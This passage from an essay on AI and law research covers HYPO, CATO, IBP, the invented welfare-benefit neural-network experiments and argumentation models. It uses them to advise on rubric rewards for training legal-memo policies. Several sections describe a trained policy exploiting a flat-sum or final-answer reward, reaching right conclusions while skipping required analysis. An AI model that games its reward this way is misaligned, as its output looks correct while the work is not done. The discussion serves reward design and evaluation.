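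The hierarchy helps a student judge how much a difference matters. To downplay a difference, the student looks for another factor that supports the same higher conclusion, or one that offsets the difference. To emphasise it, the student shows that nothing else in the case supports that conclusion.

Bench-Capon works through an example with three invented cases. *NoMeasures* is the dispute described earlier, in which the defendant bribed an employee for information that was not secret. *Bribed* is the undecided case.

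| Factor | *Deceived* (plaintiff won) | *Bribed* (undecided) | *NoMeasures* (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2p: bribed an employee | | Yes | Yes |
| F6p: security measures | Yes | Yes | |
| F26p: deception | Yes | | |
| F10d: disclosed to outsiders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F16d: could be reverse-engineered | | Yes | |
| F24d: obtainable elsewhere | Yes | | Yes |

The plaintiff in *Bribed* cites *Deceived*, which shares factors F6p and F10d with *Bribed*. The defendant points out that *Deceived* involved deception (F26p), which *Bribed* lacks, and that a competitor could work out the information from the product (F16d) in *Bribed* but not in *Deceived*. The defendant also offers *NoMeasures* as a counterexample, since it shares F2p and F10d with *Bribed* and the plaintiff lost.

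The plaintiff has an answer to each. Bribery (F2p) can substitute for deception because both are improper means. The information in *Deceived* was obtainable elsewhere (F24d), which weakened that plaintiff's secret much as F16d weakens this one. The plaintiff in *NoMeasures* took no security measures, whereas this plaintiff did (F6p).

The plaintiff could also have replied to the missing deception by arguing that *Deceived* had a weakness, F24d, that *Bribed* does not, and that this cancels the extra strength of *Deceived*. Bench-Capon finds it more convincing to substitute F2p for the deception, because bribery and deception bear on the same issue, while availability elsewhere bears on another. Counting one point per factor would make the two replies look equally good. Without the bribery, the defendant could emphasise the lack of deception, because nothing in the table would then show improper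 means.

Aleven tested CATO as a tutor with first-year law students. They improved at basic argument from cases about as much as students taught in small groups by an experienced legal-writing instructor, but the instructor's students earned higher grades on a more advanced writing assignment. CATO's students had practiced the separate moves but had not learned to combine them as well, and a rubric that rewards each part of a memo separately may have the same limitation.

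Rissland built CABARET with David Skalak to combine the case method with statutory rules. It covers the American tax deduction for a home office, where a statute sets the conditions but leaves some terms undefined. CABARET applies the conditions as rules, as the nationality program did, and uses precedents when a term needs interpreting. The rules also narrow the search, because a difference between two cases doesn't matter if it concerns an undisputed term. A rubric could combine the two methods in the same way, with an and/or tree for the statute's conditions and a comparison of strengths and weaknesses under each disputed condition.

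### Why HYPO had no numerical weights

Most case-based programs of the 1980s used a fixed ranking of features to resolve conflicts between precedents and chose the stored case with the highest matching score. Ashley thought this was a mistake, because a feature that outweighs another in most cases may not do so when other features point the other way, or when one of the two is present only to a small degree. A total score also doesn't show the comparison behind it, which is most of what a lawyer wants to know in legal argument.

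*Compare and Contrast* says that a court's decision ranks the features that support it above those that oppose it. But the ranking belongs to that combination of features, and extending it to another combination needs an argument. HYPO therefore puts off assigning weights for as long as possible and compares competing factors symbolically, an approach that *Waiting on Weighting* (Ashley and Rissland, 1988) calls "least commitment". There was also a practical reason for caution, since builders of expert systems had found that people would readily supply a rule but hesitated to attach a number to it, and might give a different number on another day.

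A weighted sum can handle some of the dependence between factors that worried Ashley. For example, a promise of confidentiality matters only if the plaintiff disclosed something. A sum can capture this with a weight of -3 for disclosure (F10d) and +3 for restrictions on the disclosure (F12p), because F12p never occurs without a disclosure.

The argument is much stronger when factors bear on different issues. In a simplified version of the law, either security measures (F6p) or a unique product (F15p) is enough for a trade secret, and either bribery (F2p) or deception (F26p) is enough for misappropriation. A plaintiff needs one factor from each pair. By the same arithmetic as for the statute that required A and B, or C and D, no choice of weights and pass mark can accept both F6p with F2p and F15p with F26p, yet reject both F6p with F15p and F2p with F26p. A plaintiff who proves only bribery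 and deception has shown misappropriation in two ways but has not shown a trade secret, and a single sum does not keep the two issues separate.

The feature rankings Ashley attacked had to apply to every dispute a case-based program handled, whereas the lawyers who wrote PRBench's rubrics set weights for one question at a time. Because they already knew the facts, they could give reverse engineering a weight of 8 in one problem and 2 in another. But the policy writes many answers to the same question, and the weights are the same for all of them, so they cannot adapt to the rest of an answer. Ashley's objection therefore applies fully to a damages analysis whose value depends on whether the memo has dealt with secrecy, and to any rubric that a designer reuses across many problems.

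### The case for weights

Training also needs something that HYPO did not: a ranking of nearly every pair of answers. HYPO's test of inclusion leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose two memos each meet each of ten criteria with probability one half, all independently. The chance that one memo meets every criterion the other meets is

$$2\left(\tfrac34\right)^{10}-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}\approx 0.11$$

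so the test would have nothing to say about 89% of pairs. For a lawyer, an unranked pair of precedents is an invitation to argue. In training it is a missing signal, and even rough weights would supply one.

Ashley's dissertation uses house prices in an example that favours weights. If two houses on a street differ only in the number of bathrooms, the difference in their prices shows what a bathroom is worth. Estate agents can use that figure to price the next house, as long as a bathroom adds about the same amount everywhere. Ashley notes that such pairs are hard to find. The designer of a rubric does not have this difficulty, because they can have memos written that differ in only one respect.

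This example uses the four-criterion rubric from the first section and four memos that all identify the secret and analyse the taking. The grades in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Secrecy analysis | Damages analysis | Flat reward | Lawyer's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| No | Yes | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, covering damages adds 0.20 to the grade of a memo that also covers secrecy but only 0.05 to the grade of one that does not, so no single weight is right and the designer needs a soft gate. If the two differences had been about equal, a plain sum would have been good enough, and simpler. A designer can check whether two criteria interact with four memos and a few lawyers, but a rubric with 20 criteria has 190 pairs, so the designer would have to choose the pairs most likely to interact.

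Weights also have a place in later work on HYPO's own dimensions. Bench-Capon (2023), in *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?*, considers when a defendant has gained a competitive advantage, which depends on both the time and the money saved. The proposed test is a weighted sum:

$$a\,D_1+b\,D_2+c\ge 0$$

*D<sub>1</sub>* and *D<sub>2</sub>* are the positions on the two dimensions, and the precedents limit where the line can run. If a court found an advantage where the defendant saved six months and $60,000, a lawyer can argue about whether five months and $60,000 is also an advantage by moving the line slightly. A sum is plausible here because time and money both measure the same head start, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Bribery cannot make up for the absence of a secret. This suggests using weights to combine criteria that contribute to the same issue, and gates or a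 tree to combine criteria that settle different issues.

### What a yes-or-no factor leaves out

CATO's factors make cases easy to compare, but they leave out differences of degree. Disclosures to seven outsiders in Crown's case, 100 in *Midland-Ross* and 6,000 in *Data General* all become the same factor, F10d. Crown therefore cannot use the factors to express its best answer to *Midland-Ross*, that it had told far fewer people.

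The change also moves a decision out of the argument. On HYPO's security dimension, the parties can dispute whether controlling access to the premises was enough. In CATO, the person who enters the case decides before the argument starts whether the precautions amount to F6p, to F19d (no security measures) or to neither. Bench-Capon's paper on hypotheticals uses "switching point" for the place on a dimension where a factor starts or stops applying. Lawyers often argue hardest over cases near that point, but a program that receives only the factors cannot identify those cases.

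The loss was limited because, by Bench-Capon's count, ten of HYPO's thirteen dimensions were already yes-or-no matters, such as whether an employee brought the plaintiff's tools to the new employer. CATO's students needed to learn what to do with differences between cases, so someone else could decide which factors were present.

A criterion that the judge scores 0 or 1 also has a switching point, usually an unstated one. If none of the policy's 16 memos analyses secrecy well enough to pass, they all get 0, and a memo that nearly passes scores no higher than one that ignores the subject. A scale from 0 to 4 would give the nearly passing memo a higher score. But it would also give the judge four boundaries to get wrong instead of one, so it is useful mainly for criteria where quality varies by degree, such as the depth of an analysis, and unnecessary for one like "Names the correct statute".

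### Testing a rubric with hypothetical answers

HYPO took its name from hypotheticals, imaginary cases that lawyers construct to test an argument. *Hypotheticals as Heuristic Device* (Rissland and Ashley, 1986) describes how the program generates a cluster of them "near" a given set of facts. American judges do something similar. When the Supreme Court heard the *Sony* case on home video recording, the justices asked what would follow if the share of programmes without copyright rose from 10% to 50%, and counsel raised it to 99.99%. Ashley analyses the justices' questions as movement along one dimension, the possible uses that infringe no copyright. Counsel also supposed that the defendant knew of infringement in the remaining 0.01%, which drew attention to a second, conflicting dimension.

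In the procedure Bench-Capon describes, an advocate proposes a test for deciding the case, a judge poses a hypothetical to show that the test is too broad or too narrow, and the advocate then keeps, modifies or abandons the test. Bench-Capon says researchers lost interest in hypotheticals once they worked with factors, because hypotheticals are mostly used to test whether the facts amount to a factor, which CATO takes as given.

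A rubric is a proposed test of this kind, and its author can attack it in the same way before training begins. Ashley lists five ways to modify a case, and four of them carry over directly:

| HYPO's modification | A test for the trade-secret rubric | Result the rubric should give |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a missing fact so that a new dimension applies | Add malice to the client's facts | The punitive-damages criterion becomes active |
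| Weaken a case along one dimension | Cut the secrecy analysis one step at a time | The judge stops giving credit where a lawyer would |
| Push one dimension to its extreme | Make the damages section ten times longer without adding substance | The reward does not rise |
| Move a winning case towards a losing one | Remove the secrecy analysis from a perfect memo | The reward falls as far as a lawyer's grade |

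The rubric from the first section fails the last of these if the lawyer's grade is 0.50, because the reward falls only to 0.70. Its author then has the advocate's three options. The author can keep the rubric and argue that a memo without a secrecy analysis is worth 0.70 to the client, modify it, perhaps by adding a gate on damages, or give it up and perhaps ask the judge for one overall grade instead. Failure score retention, which Aich and colleagues proposed, automates part of this testing by failing one core criterion at a time, but it uses only the scores. Testing with written memos also shows whether the judge notices the change.

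The tests can only cover weaknesses that somebody thinks to try, but a policy in training produces a great many answers and may find weaknesses that nobody tested. A person must also assess the results. In a case like *Data General*, HYPO could raise the number of outsiders told the secret from 6,000 to 10,000, all sworn to confidentiality. Ashley admitted that the program had no way to suggest that a secret shared with 10,000 people is no longer a secret, even if they have all promised not to tell.

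## Predicting outcomes with and without a model of the issues, 1993 to 2021

HYPO and CATO construct arguments for both sides and leave the decision to the user. A prediction of who won is either right or wrong, so predictions test more directly whether a model of the legal issues helps. In 2003, Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley ran such a test with Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program that uses CATO's factors to predict the winners of trade-secret cases. They compared it with programs that had the same factors but no model of the issues.

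### Settling a case issue by issue

IBP joins CATO's separate factor hierarchies in a single and/or tree. In *HYPO's Legacy*, Bench-Capon sets out what the tree requires: the plaintiff must win on both value and secrecy, and must also show either improper means or use of the information in breach of a confidential relationship. If each issue counts as 1 when the plaintiff wins it and 0 otherwise, the tree gives

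$$\text{claim}=V\cdot S\cdot\max(I,\;C\cdot U)$$

The letters stand for the five issues in this table, which also lists some of the factors that bear on each.

| Issue | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| *V*: information valuable | Unique product (F15p) | Could be reverse-engineered (F16d), obtainable elsewhere (F24d) |
| *S*: secrecy maintained | Security measures (F6p) | Disclosed to outsiders (F10d), no security measures (F19d) |
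| *I*: improper means | Bribery (F2p), deception (F26p) | Reverse-engineered (F25d) |
| *C*: confidential relationship | Defendant knew it was confidential (F21p) | Disclosed in negotiations (F1d), confidentiality waived (F23d) |
| *U*: information used | Identical products (F18p) | Independently generated (F17d) |

Henry Prakken summarises how IBP settles each issue in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, by Sartor, Araszkiewicz and colleagues:

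1. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, IBP predicts that this side wins the issue, unless all of them are weak.
2. If the factors conflict, IBP retrieves the precedents that contain all of the new case's factors on that issue. If the same side won every one of them, IBP predicts that side.
3. If the precedents are split, IBP adopts the hypothesis that the side with more wins will win again. It then tries to explain away each precedent that went the other way, and succeeds if that precedent contains a "knock-out" factor that the new case lacks.

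A knock-out factor describes conduct that trade-secret law plainly condemns or encourages, and raises a side's chance of winning at least 80% above its baseline. A weak factor raises that chance by less than 20%. Weak factors can support other factors, but an issue with only weak factors does not count as raised.

Mason's claim over the Lynchburg Lemonade recipe has factors on three of the five issues. The only factor on secrecy is F6p, which favours Mason. On value, the unique product (F15p) conflicts with the ease of working out the recipe (F16d), so IBP would look for precedents with both factors. It might find five, four of them won by plaintiffs. If the losing plaintiff had also disclosed the information in a public forum, and this was a knock-out factor, IBP could explain away the loss because Mason had not done so. It would treat the conflict between F21p and F1d over the confidential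 relationship in the same way.

### What the issue model added

Bench-Capon gives results for 186 cases, including CATO's 148. HYPO was not designed to predict outcomes, so the version in the comparison made no prediction when its precedents did not settle a case.

| Program | Right | Wrong | No prediction | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91% |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 | 87% |
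| HYPO, adapted | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68% |

Naive Bayes, a standard statistical learner, is the closest of the three to a flat rubric. It learns how often each factor occurs in cases that each side won, then adds up the evidence as if the factors were independent once the winner is known:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{plaintiff}\mid f)}{P(\text{defendant}\mid f)}=\log\frac{P(\text{plaintiff})}{P(\text{defendant})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(f_i\mid\text{plaintiff})}{P(f_i\mid\text{defendant})}$$

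*f<sub>i</sub>* records whether factor *i* is present, and the plaintiff is predicted to win if the total is above zero. IBP got nine more cases right than this sum did. A program that learned its own if-then rules from the factors got 88% right, slightly better than Naive Bayes. Nine cases in 186 is a modest gain for a tree that experts had to supply, though Prakken calls IBP's advantage over methods without a model of legal argument significant.

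Without the precedents, the issue model predicted only about 73% of cases correctly, fewer than Naive Bayes, mainly because it often made no prediction. When it did make one, it was right about 87% of the time. The model specifies how value and secrecy combine, but not whether a product's uniqueness outweighs the ease of copying it. HYPO, which used precedents without the issue model, was right in 93% of the cases it predicted but made no prediction in more than a quarter of cases. IBP was nearly as accurate when it made a prediction, and it made one in almost all cases.

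Dividing a case into issues lets each precedent apply to more new cases. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million combinations, so most new cases differ from every decided one. But the issue of secrecy has only five factors, three for the plaintiff and two for the defendant, which allow 32 combinations. All five issues together have fewer than 500, so a program can learn something about many of them from 186 cases. The drawback is that this approach assumes a factor on one issue doesn't change how the factors on another should count.

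Some rubric criteria resemble weak factors. A correctly formatted citation may improve an analysis of secrecy, but it should not earn credit for that analysis if the memo contains nothing else about secrecy.

The modest gap between IBP and Naive Bayes probably understates the harm a flat sum can do in training. A flat sum can favor a plaintiff who has overwhelming proof of bribery but no trade secret. Such plaintiffs are presumably rare in reported cases, so a program that misjudges them loses little accuracy. But if a reward overrates a rare kind of memo, training can teach the model to write that kind often.

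Prakken raises a different concern, that IBP predicts what a court is likely to decide rather than what it should decide. A lawyer cannot cite the fact that most similar plaintiffs won as a legal ground. Designers who fit a rubric's weights to lawyers' past grades face the same problem. If longer memos got better grades, the fitted weights might reward length, although no lawyer would give length as a reason for the grade. *Computer Models for Legal Prediction* (Ashley and Bruninghaus, 2006) compares prediction programs on their explanations as well as their accuracy. IBP shows its user the precedents that contradict its hypothesis and uses them in its arguments.

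### When a program had to find the factors

In these tests, people had read the cases and entered the factors. In *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009) added a program called SMILE that learned to find the factors in text. It read "squibs", short case summaries like those first-year law students write, which annotators had marked up for training. They tried three ways of representing the text. One treated it as an unordered collection of words, and the other two used more knowledge of language, for instance by replacing the parties' names with their roles. These two worked better, but SMILE still recognised factors only modestly well.

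When IBP received SMILE's factors instead of the human ones, its accuracy fell from 92% to 64%. The reasoning program had not changed, so the loss of 28 percentage points came from ascription. That loss is more than five times IBP's lead over Naive Bayes. Wrong factors would mislead Naive Bayes too, so the drop does not show that a tree is more fragile than a sum. For a designer with a limited budget, it suggests that if the judge often misreads memos, better criteria and a better judge will probably improve the reward more than a better tree.

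Factors are hard to find in text because facts with the same legal significance may have nothing else in common. Bench-Capon recalls a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to an automobile because each was dangerous without looking dangerous. A program that counts words has little information for connecting an urn with an elevator. Today's language models have far more, and researchers have since tested them on CATO's factors.

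SMILE's texts were also easier than those a lawyer reads at the start of a case. The squibs did not mention the outcome, but they drew on opinions by courts that had already decided which facts mattered. Prakken cites research on the European Court of Human Rights in which forecasts from documents written before judgment were considerably less accurate than classifications based on material from after the trial. The problems used to train a policy are often easier for the same reason. A lawyer who writes a problem with its rubric knows the answer, and is likely to include every relevant fact and few irrelevant ones. A policy that does well on such problems may still struggle with a client's unsorted emails.

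### Why the factors matter

Even a correct list of factors leaves out the reasons the law gives them weight. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner made this objection to case-based programs in 1993, using disputes in which a hunter sued someone who had interfered with the chase. The fact that the hunter had not yet caught the animal favours the defendant. Sartor and colleagues explain that the purpose is to prevent the needless disputes over ownership that would arise if people could claim animals they had merely chased. Berman and Hafner proposed recording the legal purposes that each factor affects. When two precedents support opposite outcomes, a lawyer can then argue that one purpose matters more than the other.

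Later researchers mostly called these purposes "values". In the model that Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor developed in the early 2000s, each factor has a name, a side it favours and a value that a decision for that side would promote. Santosh and colleagues describe a "theory" of the law in this model as a set of rules built from factors, in which preferences among the values determine preferences among the rules. One test of a theory is how many decided cases it explains.

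Suppose two precedents involve hunters who had not caught the animal they claimed. An amateur on public land lost, and a professional on their own land won. One theory is that encouraging productive work matters more than certainty about ownership. Another is that protecting landowners is the only thing that matters more. Both theories explain the precedents, but they predict different outcomes for a professional hunter on public land. The same problem can arise with graded memos. If every memo that omits the secrecy analysis also cites the wrong statute, the designer cannot tell from the grades which fault the lawyer was penalising, and needs a memo with only one of the two faults.

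AGATHA, a program that searched for such theories automatically, correctly predicted 30 of 32 trade-secret cases with an exhaustive search and 29 with a faster one. According to Bench-Capon, later programs had to use this small set because most of the case analyses behind IBP's results were not available to other researchers. With only 32 cases, each one changes the accuracy by about three percentage points, so AGATHA's results do not show whether it was better or worse than IBP.

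*Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (Grabmair, 2017) presents VJAP, a program that combines values with learned weights. For each case, VJAP builds a graph of arguments about how a decision for either side would affect the values behind trade-secret law. It balances those effects, compares the result with the trade-offs in precedents, and calculates a confidence level for each side's position. It then predicts a winner and writes out the supporting argument. The weights, learned from past cases, measure how strongly a fact affects a value, and they affect the prediction through the arguments. VJAP shows that a designer can learn weights from data without combining everything in a single sum. Prakken notes that nobody had tested whether lawyers could understand or use its explanations, and doubts that such specific models would transfer easily to other areas of law.

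Including the purposes of criteria in a rubric could help the judge decide unclear cases and resolve conflicts between criteria. With a note on the criterion "states the statutory definition", for example, the judge could know not to pass a memo that merely copies the definition. Conflicts can arise because "covers every plausible defence" protects the client from surprises, while "is short enough to act on" helps the client decide. If the client must answer a settlement offer by tomorrow, helping them decide should probably take priority. A rubric that covers many questions therefore needs some instruction about which purpose comes first, and when.

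Berman and Hafner pointed out that a defendant may win because the plaintiff lacked evidence, in which case the decision is little help in predicting the outcome of a later dispute with the same facts and better evidence. A program that learns only from the facts and the winner of each case cannot distinguish plaintiffs who lost for lack of evidence from those who lost on the law.

### An invented benefit with six conditions

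It is hard to check what a program has learned from real outcomes, because nobody can write down the complete rule behind them. In 1993 Bench-Capon avoided this problem by inventing a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, then training small neural networks on artificial decisions about it. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and more data. A person is eligible only if all six conditions hold:

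1. The person is at least 60 (for a woman) or 65 (for a man).
2. The person has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The person has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The person lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

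For each person, the networks received 12 relevant facts, 52 irrelevant numbers and the decision. Half of the 2,400 people in the training data were eligible. Each of the others was set to fail one chosen condition, but their remaining details were random, so they usually failed several more. In Bench-Capon's data, an ineligible person failed 4.1 conditions on average. The networks in the 1993 study classified about 99% of new people correctly, although they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance.

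They could do this because the other conditions caught nearly everyone. Take someone who is ineligible because of age. With random details, the chance of meeting the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital is

$$\tfrac{6}{32}\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac{3}{10}\approx 0.014$$

so a network that ignores age will still reject more than 98% of such people. Bench-Capon found that using only four of the six conditions was enough to classify 98.95% of the cases correctly.

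Bench-Capon then generated harder data, in which each ineligible person failed exactly one condition. Steging and colleagues used both kinds of data and added tests that each examined one condition while all the others were satisfied. Their age test paired both genders with ages from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their simplest network.

| Training data | Test: several failures | Test: one failure | Age test | Distance test |
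|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, several failures | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 cases, one failure | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 cases, several failures | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 cases, one failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The network in the first row scores 99% on the ordinary test but no better than chance on distance. Twenty times as much data of the same kind helps only a little. Training on 2,400 cases with a single failure each improves results on age and distance far more than training on 50,000 cases with several failures, though it slightly lowers accuracy on the ordinary test. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant numbers, the networks learned both remaining conditions almost perfectly. Such networks can therefore represent the rule, but they could do well on the original training cases without learning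 it.

### High scores that hide a missing condition

The same thing happened with a real statute. The Dutch civil code requires a person to repair damage if five conditions hold, including that the wrongful act can be imputed to that person. Steging and colleagues described cases with ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 combinations, and trained networks on 500 cases that covered about 35% of those combinations. The networks were right on about 97% of all combinations. In a separate test where only imputability could fail, they still scored between 91% and 94%.

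A network that always answered "yes" would score 87.5% on this test, because the act was imputable in seven out of every eight cases. The network with three hidden layers scored 91.5%, only four points higher. Steging and colleagues report that it wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of the cases where it should not have. Its accuracy implies a figure of about two-thirds, since 8.5% of all answers were wrong and only 12.5% of the cases were not imputable. On either figure, the network mostly failed to apply the condition in the cases where it changed the answer. Designers who check a judge on a criterion that most memos meet should likewise count separately how often the judge catches the memos that don't.

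Inspecting which inputs a network relies on cannot safely replace such tests. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, applied SHAP and LIME, two common tools that estimate how much each input contributed to an output. For the network in the third row of the table, SHAP gave high importance to both distance and patient type. The network did use both, but it combined them wrongly, as its 64% on the distance test shows. Living far away counts for an out-patient's spouse and against an in-patient's, so the effect of each fact depends on the other. SHAP and LIME explain an output as a sum of separate contributions, which makes such a relation hard to see. A reward model could similarly respond to both the secrecy analysis and the damages analysis without making the credit for one depend on the other.

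Researchers can easily miss the problem if they report only accuracy. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, used a version of the welfare data to test another method of learning from cases. Their decision trees and the best versions of their own method reached about 99.6% accuracy, but they said that a thorough evaluation of the learned reasons was outside the scope of their study. The accuracy alone doesn't show that the reasons were right, since the network that scored 64% on distance had reached 99.8% on a similar test.

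### Rewarding only the final answer

Suppose a policy earns 1 for correctly concluding whether a trade-secret claim succeeds and 0 otherwise. If most of the failing claims in its training problems lack all three elements (a secret, a wrongful taking and a loss), the policy can get nearly all of them right by checking only one element. This is hard to correct in training, because when all 16 answers to a prompt reach the right conclusion, a memo that checked every element gets the same reward as one that checked a single element and guessed the rest.

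Problems in which the claim fails on exactly one element would separate those memos. A designer could write a claim with a valuable recipe, a clear bribe and a large loss, but no secrecy measures, and then write others that each fail on a different element. The welfare results suggest that a modest number of these problems could be more useful than many more ordinary ones. The designer should also keep some of them out of training and report the results for each element separately, because an overall average can hide an element that the policy ignores.

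The choice of memos matters just as much when a designer tests a rubric against lawyers' grades. If the bad memos in the sample each fail several criteria, a flat sum gives them low scores and appears to match the lawyers' grades. With six equally weighted criteria, a memo that fails four scores 0.33, while a memo that fails only the most important one scores 0.83. The second kind may become more common as training removes the policy's more obvious faults. A rubric that worked well on early memos could therefore start to reward bad ones later, so the designer should repeat the comparison with lawyers' grades during training.

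Rewarding each step gives the policy more information than rewarding only the final answer, since a judge can mark down a missing secrecy analysis even when the conclusion is right. But the judge must then recognise that analysis in the text, which was also the problem with SMILE and is much harder than checking a yes-or-no conclusion against a known answer. A designer could use both rewards, with the final answer as a check on the judge, provided that the training problems include claims with a single defect.

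The 1993 networks and their 2021 replicas are a limited guide to today's language models. The simplest had 12 hidden units and began with no knowledge of law or language. A language model has already been trained on statutes and legal analysis before reinforcement learning begins, so it may check every element even if the reward does not require it. It can also write out its reasoning for a judge to examine, although the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. The networks learned directly from labelled decisions, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally.

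The welfare data were artificial too. Generating details at random produced many people who failed four conditions at once. Clients with such weak claims may never reach a lawyer, so real disputes could contain more people who fail only one condition. Yes-or-no answers are also easier to guess: a guess about whether a claim succeeds will often be right, whereas the damages can almost never be guessed to the dollar. The danger of rewarding a right answer reached for the wrong reason is therefore greatest for short yes-or-no conclusions, which are also the easiest to check.

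## Arguments, exceptions and burdens of proof, 1995 to 2011

The nationality program and the welfare-benefit networks compute a decision from the facts, but a court's decision also depends on what the parties have argued, conceded and proved. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, give an example from Dutch civil law. A plaintiff says there is a contract because the defendant accepted an offer. The reasoning is sound, but the claim fails without evidence of the offer and the acceptance. If the plaintiff then brings witnesses and the defendant stays silent, the court must accept the claim, even though the facts have not changed.

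In the mid-1990s researchers began to model how legal disputes proceed. Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game simulated the opening exchange of claims and denials in a civil suit, but it had no burdens or standards of proof. Later models added these, which required a theory of how arguments defeat one another.

### Which arguments survive

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments *AR* and a list of which arguments attack which. The definition does not include the arguments' content.

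In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war dispute who is blocking negotiations. The first argues that the second's government is to blame because it refuses to recognise the first's government (argument *i<sub>1</sub>*). The second replies that the first's government also refuses recognition, so it is to blame too (*a*). The first answers that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it (*i<sub>2</sub>*). Arguments *i<sub>1</sub>* and *a* attack each other, and *i<sub>2</sub>* attacks *a*.

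A set of arguments *S* defends an argument if *S* attacks all of that argument's attackers. Let *F(S)* be everything that *S* defends:

$$F(S)=\{A\in AR : S \text{ attacks every argument that attacks } A\}$$

The grounded extension is the smallest set that *F* leaves unchanged. In a finite framework, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying *F* until nothing new appears:

$$F(\emptyset)=\{i_2\},\qquad F(\{i_2\})=\{i_1,i_2\},\qquad F(\{i_1,i_2\})=\{i_1,i_2\}$$

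Nothing attacks *i<sub>2</sub>*, so it enters at once. It defeats *a*, so *a* never enters. Since *a* was the only threat to *i<sub>1</sub>*, *i<sub>1</sub>* enters next.

Without *i<sub>2</sub>*, the other two arguments attack each other and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines a more permissive alternative, the preferred extension, which is a largest possible set of arguments that do not conflict and that together defend themselves. This example would have two, {*i<sub>1</sub>*} and {*a*}, and a reasoner could defend either. For a memo writer, an empty grounded extension signals an open question of the kind Gardner's program left to a judge or jury.

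### Attacking the conclusion or the step

Modgil and Prakken point out that Dung's theory does not specify how to build arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge. Their framework, ASPIC+, builds arguments by chaining rules. Some rules are strict and others are defeasible, meaning that their conclusions hold unless an exception or a stronger argument defeats them. Prakken and Sartor, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, use a simplified version with three kinds of attack. The distillery's argument against Mason can illustrate them: an experienced bartender testifies that others can easily duplicate the recipe, so they can. The replies to this argument below are invented.

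| Attack | What it targets | Reply for Mason |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The conclusion | Another bartender tried to copy the drink and failed |
| Undercutting | The step from testimony to conclusion | The bartender had seen the list of ingredients before tasting |
| Undermining | An assumption behind the argument | The drink the bartender tasted was not Mason's |

A rebuttal succeeds only if it is at least as strong as the argument it attacks. The other two kinds of attack don't require this comparison. An undercutter also leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Gordon and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red but a red light is shining on it. Because of the light, the object's appearance no longer counts as evidence that it is red, but the light is no reason to think it isn't red.

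Many rubrics test only the conclusion. Suppose a memo puts the client's loss at $2 million by assuming that the client would have had no competitors. The figure may be right, but the memo gives no good reason to believe it. The memo would still meet a criterion such as "estimates damages at about $2 million", so the rubric needs another criterion for the method.

### Schemes and their critical questions

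The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of defeasible argument, which he called argumentation schemes. Each comes with critical questions that an opponent can use to challenge it. In the scheme for expert opinion, a source *E* is an expert in some field, *E* asserts a statement *A* in that field, and so *A* is plausibly true. Gordon and colleagues list the six questions:

1. How credible is *E* as an expert?
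2. Is *E* an expert in the field that *A* belongs to?
3. Does what *E* said imply *A*?
4. Is *E* reliable?
5. Is *A* consistent with what other experts say?
6. Does evidence support *A*?

Argumentation theorists disagreed about whether asking such a question defeats the argument until its proponent answers, or whether the challenger must also bring evidence. Gordon and colleagues think it depends on the question. Asking about an expert's credibility or supporting evidence is enough, because experts can normally show both. A challenger who alleges that the expert is unreliable must give an example, since it is easier to show one lapse than to prove there were none.

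According to Sartor and colleagues, Walton's schemes became widespread in AI and law only after two journal papers in 2003. In one of them, Bart Verheij gave a legal scheme: a person has committed a crime, and the crime carries up to *n* years in prison, so the person can receive up to *n* years. One critical question is whether the act was justified.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson later wrote schemes for trade-secret cases. When a party cites a precedent, the opponent can ask whether there is a counterexample, whether a factor distinguishes the two cases, whether a claimed factor is really present, or whether a further factor weakens the case. Asking whether a factor is present lets the parties argue about which factors apply, which CATO had left to whoever entered the case. For instance, if the plaintiff relies on security measures, the defendant can ask whether they were adequate.

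Critical questions are a good source of criteria because they list the ways an argument of a given type tends to fail. If a memo relies on a precedent, its rubric could include "addresses the strongest contrary precedent". But these criteria need activation conditions. A rubric that awarded points for all six questions whenever a memo cited an expert would train the policy to recite them, even if nobody had reason to doubt the expert.

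### How Carneades evaluates a statement

Carneades, named after a Greek sceptic, turns critical questions into premises of the argument. An argument has a conclusion, a direction (for or against it) and a set of premises of three types. An **ordinary premise** needs support from the start. An **assumption** holds until someone questions it. An **exception** defeats the argument if someone establishes it. Each statement also has a status that changes during the dispute:

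| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise satisfied? | Assumption satisfied? | Exception kept out? |
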